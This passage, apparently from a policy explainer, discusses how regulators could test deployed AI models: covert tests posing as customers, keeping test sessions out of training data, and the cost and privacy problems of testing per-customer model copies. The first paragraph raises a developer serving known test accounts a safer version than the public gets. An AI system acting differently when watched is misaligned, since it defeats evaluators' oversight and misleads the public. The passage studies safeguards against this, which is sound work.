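Secret tests are harder to keep out of the training data. A regulator might pose as an ordinary customer to check that the public gets the same model as the evaluators. The developer would not know which sessions were tests, so it might train on them. If the regulator identified its accounts in advance, the developer could give them a safer version. The regulator could instead identify the accounts after the conversations but before the next update, which in the example leaves less than five hours. It could also use each question only once and accept that a few test sessions will enter the training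 data.

### The cost of testing private copies

The schedule works because all customers share one model. If a thousand customers each had their own copy that changed five times a day, the developer would need to run 5,000 one-hour tests a day, with about 208 running at any moment. It could fully test only a small sample of the copies.

Evaluators can test a copy without reading the customer's conversations, because they can supply their own questions. But a copy trained on a law firm's files might reveal confidential details in its answers. If the copy failed a test, investigators would probably need the firm's records to find out why. Wilf-Townsend warns that continuous monitoring of individual copies could raise privacy concerns.

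The developer could intrude less on customers by running the quick tests automatically on its own machines and sending the regulator only the scores. A person would look at a customer's data only after a failure, and only with the customer's permission or a legal order. This would not work for copies on customers' own computers, where a regulator would have to inspect private machines or rely on the owners to run the tests.
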